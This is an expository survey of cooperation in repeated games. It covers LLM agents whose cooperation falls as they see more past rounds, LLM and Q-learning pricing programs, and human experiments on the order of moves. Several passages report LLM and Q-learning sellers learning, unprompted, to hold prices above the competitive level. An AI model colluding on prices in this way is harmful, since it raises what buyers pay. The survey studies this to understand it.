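Players can only reward or punish what they can see, but they don't need to see much. Tit-for-tat uses only the last round, and grim trigger uses only whether anyone has ever defected. A longer record shouldn't hurt a player who can ignore the parts it doesn't need.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that LLM agents often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. They had copies of seven models play each other in four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The prompt always gave a 99% chance of another round and told the agents to aim for long-term reward.

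In the prisoner's dilemma, letting agents see one past round raised cooperation from 3% to 100% for Gemma-3-12B and from 36% to 100% for Llama-3.3-70B. This fits the theory well, since an agent that can't see the past can't make its cooperation depend on what its partner did, however long the game.

Showing models more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. Llama-4-Scout fell from 83% to 46% in the public goods game. Some drops were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in a game about trusting others with money. Five of the seven models cooperated practically all the time in the prisoner's dilemma whether they saw one round or 80, so the declines were mostly in the other three games.

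Liu, Li and colleagues propose a mechanism that starts with a stray defection. The partner retaliates, and both moves stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds. Each further retaliation adds another defection to the record, until past conflicts dominate what the agents read. An agent that sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing the earlier defections, which has an effect like forgiveness.

In the agents' written reasoning, words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with 80 visible rounds as with two. Words about cooperation were rarer with 80, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. So the agents seem to think less about what they could gain together, without becoming more suspicious.

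In one experiment, an agent that saw 80 past rounds cooperated less than its partner, which saw only two. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. Another experiment kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the prompt alone cannot have caused the drop. But a sensible player would also cooperate more with a partner who seemed to have cooperated 78 times, so the recovery doesn't show that the models were making a mistake before.

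The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, which was not in the training data. This supports the idea that thinking about the future protects cooperation, but 98% of the training examples also ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as to look ahead.

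Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation as well. In the game where reasoning lowered its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it answered directly. Training seems to make the decline worse. When Liu, Du and colleagues extended the visible history from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 point on average in base models, 8 in models trained on examples and 11 in models trained further.

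*The Memory Curse* kept the stated chance of another round at 99% in all its experiments. In theory, future rounds should carry the same heavy weight in all these games, yet the same model could cooperate almost always or hardly at all, depending on how much of the past it saw.

### Q-learning programs

A Q-learner takes future rounds into account through the discount factor δ in its update rule, so it needs neither a description of those rounds nor an understanding of why they matter. Suppose it plays against grim trigger with the payoffs 50, 40, 25 and 12, and its estimates have become accurate. At δ = 0.3, the estimate for always cooperating is 40/0.7, or about 57, and the estimate for defecting is 50 + 0.3 × 25/0.7, or about 61. At δ = 0.5, the estimates are 80 and 75. The action with the higher estimate changes from defection to cooperation at the grim-trigger threshold of 0.4.

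Two Q-learners that adapt to each other have no such guarantee, because neither faces a fixed partner. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma still respond to the continuation probability and the payoffs, and that largely the same factors raise cooperation among programs as among people. The programs cooperated less than people where cooperation was very risky or not an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs colluded less when they shared a lower discount factor.

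### LLM agents that set prices

Sellers in a repeated market face the same choice between a gain now and profits later. The LLM sellers studied by Fish and colleagues raised prices above the competitive level, apparently faster than Q-learners do, and kept them there when the products differed in quality or demand fluctuated. But the sellers in each market were much alike, whereas real competitors may use different software, data and instructions.

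Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which of these differences matter. Their sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. Each seller's prompt specified a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller or 0 for a short-sighted one. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was $1.92.

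| Sellers | Average price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| One patient LLM, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | +8% |
| One patient LLM, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | +2% |
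| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | +21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | +3% |

The contrast between the first two rows is among the clearest evidence that LLM agents can respond to a stated horizon. Patient sellers often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, while short-sighted sellers competed prices down to the level the theory predicts.

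Most differences between sellers lowered prices, with the exception of model size. The larger model tended to set a stable price and the smaller one gradually followed it, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle. Sellers paired with a Q-learner and groups of five did not settle within 1,000 rounds. For these, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the last round, which may somewhat understate what buyers paid.

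The theory explains why hiding a rival's prices should make collusion harder. If a seller detects undercutting only with probability ρ, the other risks punishment less often, and the threshold for δ rises from (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *d*) to

(*t* − *c*) / [*t* − *c* + ρ(*c* − *d*)].

With payoffs of 50, 40 and 25, the threshold is 10/(10 + 15ρ), where ρ is the probability that the rival notices a defection. The threshold is 0.4 when the rival notices every defection, 0.57 when it notices half and 0.87 when it notices one in ten.

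The mixed pair fits the theory less closely. A seller with a discount factor of 0 should always undercut, and a patient rival should expect that, so the price should fall to $1.47, but it stayed 10% higher. Keppo and colleagues also count stable prices above the competitive level as collusion, whereas Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment. Some of the high prices may therefore come from sellers that failed to find their best reply.

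A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini makes this more likely. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, far above the price that would have maximized their combined profit. Two short-sighted sellers charged $1.05, barely more than their costs of $1 and so low that either could have earned more by raising its price. GPT-5-mini reacted to the stated discount factor in the right direction, but too strongly in both cases. Patient sellers told to avoid collusion charged $1.04.

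### What the models may be responding to

LLM training data probably includes a great deal about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to defect when the end is near. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall is of limited use in their tournaments because they varied the chance of the game ending and included other LLMs as opponents. But a model could apply the general lesson to a chance of ending it hadn't seen before. Gemini's near-total defection when that chance was 75% is consistent with the textbook advice.

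Where a model learned to cooperate matters mainly because its cooperation in a famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, may not carry over to others. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma as long as it could see at least one past round. In the public goods game, which poses a similar conflict, its cooperation fell from 75% with two visible rounds to 4% with 80. The model's familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma may explain the difference, but the games also differ in their payoffs and number of players.

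Wording is a more immediate problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave different answers to two wordings of the same single-round game. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found an equally large effect in a bluffing game. Changing the game's description raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 66% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. Testing a model with a single prompt can therefore be misleading, and even a comparison between two models may depend on the prompt.

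Their audit also corrects errors in the first version of their study. A limit on answer length had cut some models off before they chose a move, and the software had silently filled in a fixed one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the first version had compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known end. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models could not reason backwards from an end they didn't know about, and cooperation can be an equilibrium if players think the game is likely enough to continue. For these reasons, the fact that cooperation stayed around 90% through round 15 in the valid answers is not evidence that the models ignored the horizon.

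It is unclear how much weight an LLM gives to future rounds. The model typically produces each move in a separate response, and its points exist only as text in the next prompt. Only its instructions or the habits it acquired in training can give it a reason to consider later rounds. This is why Liu, Li and colleagues explicitly told their agents to pursue long-term reward.

In theory, a low δ has the same effect whether the game will probably end soon or the player cares little about the future. For LLMs, the reason may matter a lot. The models tested by Zheng and colleagues barely reacted to the chance of another round, while the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment reacted strongly to an instruction about how much to value later profits. An agent's instructions may therefore affect its patience more than the actual length of the interaction does, but the experiments used different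 models and games, so they don't settle the matter.

### What a proof about "reasonably reasoning" agents assumes

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents of a certain kind, playing an infinitely repeated game, will eventually behave almost as they would in some equilibrium, even if nobody has trained them to do so.

Each agent starts with a list of strategies that the other player might be using and a probability for each. After every round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. It then picks one strategy from the list at random, according to those probabilities, and chooses the plan that does best against it over the rest of the game. Kang adopts this random step because studies suggest that LLMs behave more like samplers of possible beliefs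 than exact maximisers.

The main result requires every agent to see all past actions and know the payoffs, though an extension allows agents to learn their own payoffs from noisy experience. The list must contain the other player's true strategy, and play must eventually rule out every alternative that would call for a different plan. The proof excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. Under these conditions, the agents' predictions become accurate for the path that play takes, and their plans become nearly the best replies to each other.

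The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose two such agents play the game with the 40-point payoff at δ = 0.75, and each thinks that the other follows either grim trigger or permanent defection. If both happen to pick grim trigger, they cooperate in the first round, which rules out permanent defection, and they keep cooperating. If both happen to pick permanent defection, the first round rules out grim trigger and they defect forever. Both outcomes satisfy the theorem, although cooperation is worth 40 points a round and defection 25.

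Kang analyses agents that predict only the other player's next move and choose the best reply to it. These agents converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. An agent can therefore predict its partner perfectly and still never cooperate, because it doesn't consider how its own move will affect later rounds.

Real LLMs may not meet the proof's conditions. Another LLM's true strategy may depend on its prompt and on the entire history, and there is no obvious reason for it to appear on a short list of strategies. The proof also gives each agent a fixed discount factor, which assumes a lasting interest in future payoffs that an LLM may lack. In Kang's experiments, the planning agent runs on Qwen 3.5-27B, which chooses a label for its opponent's strategy from a menu. The procedure then simulates several possible replies and selects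 the one with the highest value. Part of the foresight therefore comes from this procedure, and the model might not look ahead without it.

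## Moving at the same time or in turn

The theory so far has mostly assumed that both players choose at the same moment in each round. In many real dealings, one side acts first and the other sees what it did. A lender hands over money before the borrower decides whether to repay, and a seller can often look up a rival's new price before setting its own.

### A single round in sequence

As backward induction showed, players who care only about their own points also defect when they play a single round in sequence. When both choose at once, A does better by defecting whatever it believes about B, but when A moves first, its choice can influence B's, so A's best choice depends on how it expects B to respond. Suppose A thinks that B will answer defection with defection, but will return cooperation with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns A an average of 40*q* + 12(1 − *q*) points and defecting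 earns 25, so cooperating earns at least as much if *q* is at least 13/28, or about 0.46. Moving in sequence can therefore produce cooperation even in a single round, if enough second movers return it when they would earn more by defecting.

*Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with people from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, two players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5. Nearly half of the people were willing to return a first mover's cooperation, and 15% would have cooperated even after a defection. Against such partners, a first mover would have averaged 16.75 points by cooperating, only slightly more than the 16 from defecting. According to Ghidoni and Suetens, whether sequential moves raise cooperation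 in single-round experiments seems to depend on the payoffs and on who takes part.

### The same threshold with less risk

Now let the sequential round repeat, with A always moving first and both players using grim trigger. After A has cooperated, B faces the same choice as a player in the simultaneous game, so it cooperates only if δ is at least 0.4.

A no longer gains from defecting. If it defects, B sees this and defects in the same round, so A gets 25 points at once and never the 50. A would keep cooperating at any δ, but only if B does too, so the threshold for the pair remains 0.4.

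The strategic risk does change. The table gives each player's expected total at δ = 0.5 if both choose at the start between conditional cooperation and permanent defection.

| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A (first) cooperates conditionally** | 80 | 37 |
| **A always defects** | 50 | 50 |
| **B (second) cooperates conditionally** | 80 | 50 |
| **B always defects** | 75 | 50 |

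B loses nothing by being willing to cooperate. If A defects, B sees this in time to defect too, so B never gets the 12 points of a lone cooperator. The confidence B needs in its partner falls from 0.72 in the simultaneous game to zero.

A can still end up with 12 points. Ghidoni and Suetens argue that its required confidence is also zero, because A knows B's payoffs and can work out that B will return cooperation. This assumes that A trusts B to reason correctly and to care only about points. But even if A doubts this, it is better off than in the simultaneous game. It risks 13 points to gain 30, so it should cooperate if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate conditionally is at least 13/43, or about 30%. The gain was only 5 points when the moves were simultaneous, because a defector could then count on exploiting a cooperator in the first round.

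### An experiment with both orders

Ghidoni and Suetens tested this with 540 participants in Valencia, using the six combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. Of the participants, 180 played simultaneously and 360 in sequence. Each played 50 repeated games, with a new random partner each time and, in the sequential version, a new random role. The table compares first-round cooperation in the last 20 games, when participants were experienced.

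| Payoff from mutual cooperation | δ | Required confidence, simultaneous | Required confidence, sequential | Effect of moving in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | cooperating never pays | cooperating never pays | no significant change, close to 0% in both |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 | about +40 points |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | about +40 points |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | about +40 points |
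| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0 | slightly higher, not significant |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0 | no significant change, close to 100% in both |

The three large increases, of between 38 and 41 percentage points, occurred where cooperation was an equilibrium but simultaneous players had the most reason to fear defection. The grim-trigger threshold was the same whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, so this is strong evidence for strategic risk as an explanation of why people fail to cooperate.

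First movers contributed to the increase too. In the three settings with large effects, they cooperated more often than players who moved simultaneously, so they evidently expected second movers to respond. They were mostly right, since second movers returned cooperation between 44% and 95% of the time, depending on the setting, and rarely cooperated after a defection. With practice over the 50 games, cooperation rose in all five sequential settings where it was an equilibrium, but in only two of the simultaneous ones.

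The simplest version of the theory predicts full cooperation in those five sequential settings. Actual cooperation was lower, and still rose with the payoff from cooperating and with δ. Differences between people explain much of this. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, most of the second movers' cooperative replies came from a few participants. In the more favourable settings, most defections came from a few others. A first mover who does not know which kind of partner they have still takes a risk.

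Such differences may also matter below the threshold. Ghidoni and Suetens found no significant effect there, but Melis Kartal and Wieland Müller found an increase of about 20 points in an experiment with games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. The benefit of moving in sequence may depend on both sides knowing the payoffs. Ghidoni and Suetens point to an experiment by Alistair Wilson and Emanuel Vespa in which only one side fully knew the payoffs, and cooperation did not become the usual outcome.

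### How fast the players can react

A second mover can reply within the same round. If both players can change their actions at any moment and see each other's changes instantly, either can reply almost immediately to the other. Friedman and Oprea (2009), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma this way in 60-second games. The students earned points continuously, according to how long they spent in each cell of the payoff table, and the computer showed each change of action in less than 50 milliseconds.

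In the continuous sessions, both players cooperated about 71% of the time on average. The figure was 31% when other students played the same games in eight separate steps, seeing each other's choice only at the end of each step, and about 3% when they made only one choice for the whole minute. By the second half of the continuous sessions, the typical pair cooperated 81% of the time even with the least favourable payoffs, and 93% with the most favourable.

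Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps per minute from 2 to 60, using a single set of payoffs. Cooperation fell almost linearly as steps got longer. Their fitted line puts mutual cooperation at about 56% with one-second steps, 45% with 7.5-second steps and 7% with 30-second steps.

Moving faster helps cooperation because it reduces both what a player gains by defecting for one step and what it loses by trying to restart cooperation. Suppose the points in the payoff table from the earlier examples are what a player would earn in a full minute. With 30-second steps, a player gains 5 points by defecting on a cooperator for one step and loses 6.5 by trying to restart cooperation with a defector. With one-second steps, the gain shrinks to 0.17 points and the loss to 0.22. If the partner responds to an attempt halfway through the minute, the player earns about 7 points more over the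 remaining time.

The students' behaviour fits this explanation. In the continuous games, spells of mutual cooperation lasted 15 to 20 seconds on average, and spells of mutual defection only three to five. One player exploited the other for about a second at a time. Roughly 40% of the attempts to leave mutual defection raised the player's payoff, often by a lot, and most of the others barely lowered it. Cooperation rose for the first 10 to 20 seconds and dropped sharply only in the last five.

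Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of these games, since the players know when the minute will end. But a continuous game has no last moment from which to reason backward, because there are always later moments between any given moment and the end. In 1989, Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe developed a theory of such games in which full cooperation is the only equilibrium left after excluding weakly dominated strategies (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse). Friedman and Oprea think their results fit this theory best. A rival theory allows almost any pattern of play, so their data cannot contradict it.

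Ghidoni and Suetens note that players in continuous play interact more often, see their partner's choice before making their own, and decide when to move. The two experiments help to separate the effects of these changes. In Friedman and Oprea's games with a varying number of steps, players still chose simultaneously within each step, so the increase in cooperation came from more frequent interaction. Ghidoni and Suetens kept the expected number of rounds the same and changed only the order of moves, which also had a large effect.

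Faster reactions also help cooperation in games with a random end. Cooperation is not an equilibrium at δ = 0.3, because the threshold is 0.4. But if the players could react twice as often, the probability of continuing after each half-round would be √0.3, or about 0.55, which is above the threshold.

### Taking turns with choices that stay in force

Two firms that publish their price lists in alternate months each see the other's prices before choosing, but must keep their own prices fixed while the rival replies. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed the standard model of games in which players move in turn. *A theory of dynamic oligopoly, III* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) describes the simplest version, in which the firms take turns to change their actions and each action stays fixed for two periods. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) uses this timing to represent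 short-run commitment.

In a Markov perfect equilibrium of a game with alternating moves, a player's choice depends only on the action the rival is currently committed to, not on anything earlier. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, no action is in force when the players choose, so the only equilibrium of this kind is defection in every round. When players alternate, each can respond to the action the rival chose on the previous turn, and cooperation becomes possible.

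The obvious strategy is to copy the rival's current action. With the usual payoffs, this is an equilibrium only if δ is between 0.40 and about 0.46. Below that range, a player would rather exploit a cooperator. Above it, a player facing a defector would rather cooperate and earn 12 points for one period, because the defector will copy the cooperation and both will then earn 40 per period. At δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 132 points in total and continuing to defect is worth 100, so the threat to copy a defection is not credible.

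A milder punishment solves the problem. For example, at δ = 0.75, each player can always respond to cooperation by cooperating, and respond to defection by cooperating about 41% of the time. A player facing a defector then expects 132 points from either action, so it has no reason to change how often it cooperates. A player facing a cooperator expects 160 points from continuing to cooperate and 157 from defecting, so it cooperates. Players who can remember more of the past could also use grim trigger, which again sustains cooperation when δ is at least 0.4.

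*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, by Maskin and Tirole, finds two kinds of equilibrium in the price-setting version. In one, the price stays constant because each firm expects its rival to match a price cut but not a price rise. In the other, called an Edgeworth cycle, the firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the process starts again. In both, profits stay above those of ordinary price competition. Researchers have since had Q-learning programs take turns setting prices in the same way.

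When players alternate and their choices persist, each can exploit the other's standing choice for a period. This game is easy to confuse with the one in Ghidoni and Suetens's experiment, where a leader and a follower made fresh choices in every round and only the follower could exploit the other player, for one round. *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N* (2026) adds to the confusion by using "alternating" for a game with a fixed leader in every round.

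Results for simultaneous games do not always carry over to alternating ones. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park et al., 2022) studies strategies that remember only one round. If players never make mistakes, the same strategies can enforce cooperation in both kinds of game, but if they occasionally make errors, the two games require different strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a high payoff and switches after a low one, is successful in the simultaneous game. Suppose two players using it are cooperating, count 40 and 50 points as high, and A defects by mistake. In the simultaneous game, B switches to defection, both then receive 25, and both switch back to cooperation. If they take turns, A returns to cooperation first. B then receives 50 points and keeps defecting, and the pair can't get back to mutual cooperation without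 another error.

*Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) models how strategies evolve in a population whose members take turns and whose choices also change their environment. Cooperation is typically harder to establish in this model than when everyone moves at once, so the benefit that Ghidoni and Suetens found for a fixed leader and follower may not extend to every game played in turn.

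Taking turns has a clearer advantage when the players' interests coincide. Suppose two players earn 40 each if both choose X, 25 each if both choose Y, and nothing if their choices differ. If they move simultaneously, they can be stuck on Y forever, since neither gains by switching alone. If they alternate, one can switch to X, accept a period with no payoff, and expect the other to follow. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) proves that when players in such a game alternate and are patient enough, the best payoff is the only equilibrium payoff. This result does not hold in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner who always defects has no reason to follow a switch to cooperation, and permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

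### Language models in sequential games

Few experiments change only the order of moves for LLM agents. Several others have tested models only in the sequential game, usually for a single round. Bauer and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same game as their human comparison group, 200 times each. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o 50 times on each of six sets of payoffs and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

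| | Cooperates as first mover | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Bauer and colleagues' comparison | 57% | 47% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 93% | 68.5% |
| People in Lu and colleagues' comparison | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |

GPT-4o looks like an almost perfect conditional cooperator, but it hardly responded to the payoffs, whereas people cooperated more when cooperation earned more. Its first moves also did not always fit its stated predictions of how its partner would respond. In one version, mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector earned 90 and a lone cooperator 10. GPT-4o estimated a 63% chance that its partner would cooperate if GPT-4o cooperated first, and a 32% chance if it defected. By those estimates, cooperating would earn about 32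 points on average and defecting 39, yet GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time.

Bauer and colleagues interpret the older models more favourably. They find that 97% of GPT-4's responses are consistent with a player who cares about fairness and total payoffs as well as its own points, compared with 79% of people's. Lu and colleagues also tested the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which, unlike the older models, almost never cooperated in either role, as backward induction predicts for selfish players.

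In both studies, the models stated what they would do in each role, so the second-mover figures describe plans, not replies to a partner's actual move. A model might behave differently after a real defection. More importantly, we cannot tell from GPT-4o's 97% whether moving first made it more cooperative, because there is no simultaneous version of the same game to compare it with. GPT-4o may cooperate in any game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

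*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) comes closer to a practical use of sequential moves. Its LLM agents contribute to a shared task one after another, and each sees what earlier agents have done. But the payoffs are also altered to make contributing the equilibrium. In a simulated example with three agents, the first contributes 0.267 out of a possible 1 and the other two contribute 1 each. Any cooperation could therefore come from the altered payoffs, the order of moves or both.

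### What a clean test would need

A clean test of move order would have copies of one model play a repeated game both simultaneously and in turn, with the same payoffs, continuation probability and instructions. The only difference would be whether the second player's prompt includes the first player's move from the current round. Comparing different models would not work, because Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% among 25 models on the same games. The model should also cooperate at an intermediate rate when moves are simultaneous, because one that always or never cooperates leaves little room for move order to have an effect.

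The order in which the software calls the models is separate from the order of moves in the game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents write their messages one after another, but the software holds back the first message until both are ready, so the exchange is simultaneous in the game-theoretic sense. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the order of the two calls varies at random between rounds, to reduce any bias from an agent's position. A test of move order could use both precautions. It could also include a version in which the prompt tells one agent that it moves first but that its partner will not see the move, to check whether the words "first" and "second" alone affect behavior.

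Ghidoni and Suetens's six settings would be good test games because theory predicts in which of them the order of moves should matter. When mutual cooperation pays 40 points and δ is 0.5, a model that responds to strategic risk should cooperate much more if players move in turn than if they move at the same time. Order should make little difference when the payoff is 32 at the same δ, or 48 at δ = 0.75. If moving in turn raised cooperation by the same amount in all six settings, the model would probably be reacting to the wording. With 100 independent games in each order, the standard error of the difference in first-round cooperation would be at most about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one in people.

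## How the timing of price updates affects collusion between learning algorithms

Two pricing programs can change their prices at the same time, in turn, or at unrelated times. Economists have tested all three arrangements with Q-learners and found that the effect of timing depends on what each program can observe about its rival's price.

### A scale for collusion

To compare markets with different costs and prices, economists convert profits into a collusion index:

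index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Each seller earns the competitive profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly profit when the two choose the prices that maximise their combined profit. In the payoff table these are 25 and 40 points, so two sellers who average 37 points have an index of (37 − 25)/(40 − 25), or 0.8.

The index does not show how the sellers earned their profits. Two sellers who take turns exploiting each other average 31 points, for an index of 0.4. The index is also 0.4 when both sellers charge the high price in 40% of rounds and the low price in the rest.

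### Pricing at the same moment

In the simulation by Calvano and colleagues that prompted much of this research, two Q-learners set prices at the same time in each round. Their products were similar but not identical, so a seller that undercut its rival took many, but not all, of the rival's customers. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, as in the market where Keppo and colleagues later tested LLM sellers.

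Each program chose from 15 prices and could see both prices from the previous round. It therefore faced 225 possible situations and kept an estimate for each price in each situation, or 3,375 estimates in total. The discount factor was 0.95. In round *t*, a program picked a random price with probability e^(−β*t*), so it explored constantly at first and less often over time. In the version that the researchers studied most closely, this probability was 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

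They tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate α, running 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average index was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination, although the programs had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. In the version they studied most closely, it was 0.85. The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of those sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually every two rounds.

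To test whether a threat of retaliation supported these prices, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next round, and the two prices climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven rounds. From a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the other program had undercut it by a little or a lot. The forced cut lowered the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs priced even lower before recovering, which would not happen in a system that simply drifts back to its resting point.

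None of the programs learned grim trigger. While they are still exploring, one will eventually pick a low price by chance, and grim trigger would then trap both in a long price war. The strategies they did learn restart cooperation after almost any disturbance.

High prices largely disappeared when punishment could not work. In this market, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least about 0.4, and at 0.35 the index fell to 0.16. The index was also low for programs with no memory of past prices. These small values overstate the collusion, because two programs that choose the listed price just above the competitive one have an index of about 0.12.

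With α and β in the middle of the tested ranges, programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round, though profits began to rise much earlier. The programs also learned behavior specific to their partners. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

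### Taking turns

Competing sellers rarely change prices at the same instant, so Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. The study used Maskin and Tirole's model, in which each price stays in force while the rival responds. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer. Because each program saw only its rival's current price and chose from seven possible prices, it needed 49 estimates instead of 3,375.

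In 667 of 1,000 runs, the programs reached an equilibrium with a fixed price and profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, they charged the monopoly price. The other 333 runs generally ended in Edgeworth cycles of gradual undercutting and sudden price rises.

Klein also forced one program to cut its price in the 241 monopoly runs. The two programs then undercut each other, which cost the first program more than it had gained from the cut, and within several rounds the price jumped back to the monopoly level. So programs that take turns can also learn to punish price cuts, even though each one bases its price only on its rival's current price.

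With 25 available prices instead of seven, almost no runs reached an equilibrium and cycles became the usual outcome. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the programs shared them unequally. One program always raised its price first, which reduced its profit, and its rival earned about as much as under a shared monopoly, or more. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, each firm decides at random whether to raise its price or wait for the other to do it. Klein's programs could not learn to randomize because a Q-learner that has stopped exploring always picks the price with the highest estimated value.

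These results are not directly comparable with an index based on the single-round equilibrium, because Klein's competitive benchmark is the profit from the most competitive Edgeworth cycle. That profit is 0.061 per round, compared with 0.125 at the monopoly price. This benchmark is stricter than the usual zero point because prices in such a cycle are above cost much of the time.

Klein suggests that a regulator could prevent this kind of collusion by making sellers update their prices at the same time. A program that can react only to a current price would then have nothing to react to. But the rule would not stop programs that remember past prices from colluding, as Calvano and colleagues' simulation shows. It could even encourage another kind of high price, which arises between programs with no memory.

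### High prices without memory

A Q-learner without memory keeps just one estimate for each action, so it cannot punish a rival. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two such programs can still cooperate much of the time through a mechanism they call "spontaneous coupling".

The effect of timing is easiest to follow using the payoff table and programs that give no weight to future rounds. Each estimate of an action's value is then a running average of that action's recent payoffs.

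1. Both programs cooperate and earn 40, so their estimates for cooperating stay near 40. Occasionally one defects at random and earns 50, which raises its estimate for defecting.
2. When A's estimate for defecting becomes the higher of the two, A switches to defecting. B now earns 12 by cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating falls and it soon defects as well.
3. Both earn 25, and their estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating barely change, because a program revises an estimate only when it takes that action.
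4. Once defecting looks worse than cooperating to both programs, both go back to cooperating. They earn 40 again, and the cycle restarts.

Suppose that at the third step each program's estimate is 38 for cooperating and 39 for defecting, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one round of mutual defection, the estimate for defecting falls to 0.9 × 39 + 0.1 × 25 = 37.6. Both programs therefore cooperate in the next round, earn 40, and raise their estimate for cooperating to 38.2. Because they switch together, neither receives the 12 it would earn by cooperating alone.

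Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two learning algorithms playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with $2 and can put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* and is then split equally. At *g* = 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. The algorithms chose at random 10% of the time. They mostly defected when *g* was low and mostly cooperated when it was high, with irregular spells of defection.

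The mechanism depends on exploration being rare. For programs that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove, in a continuous-time approximation, that cooperation disappears if the share of random choices is at least

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*).

The threshold is just under 10% at *g* = 1.1 and about 67% at *g* = 1.8. Below it, the programs may cooperate or defect, depending on their initial estimates. The threshold may explain why Calvano and colleagues' memoryless programs, which explored heavily for a long time, raised prices so little.

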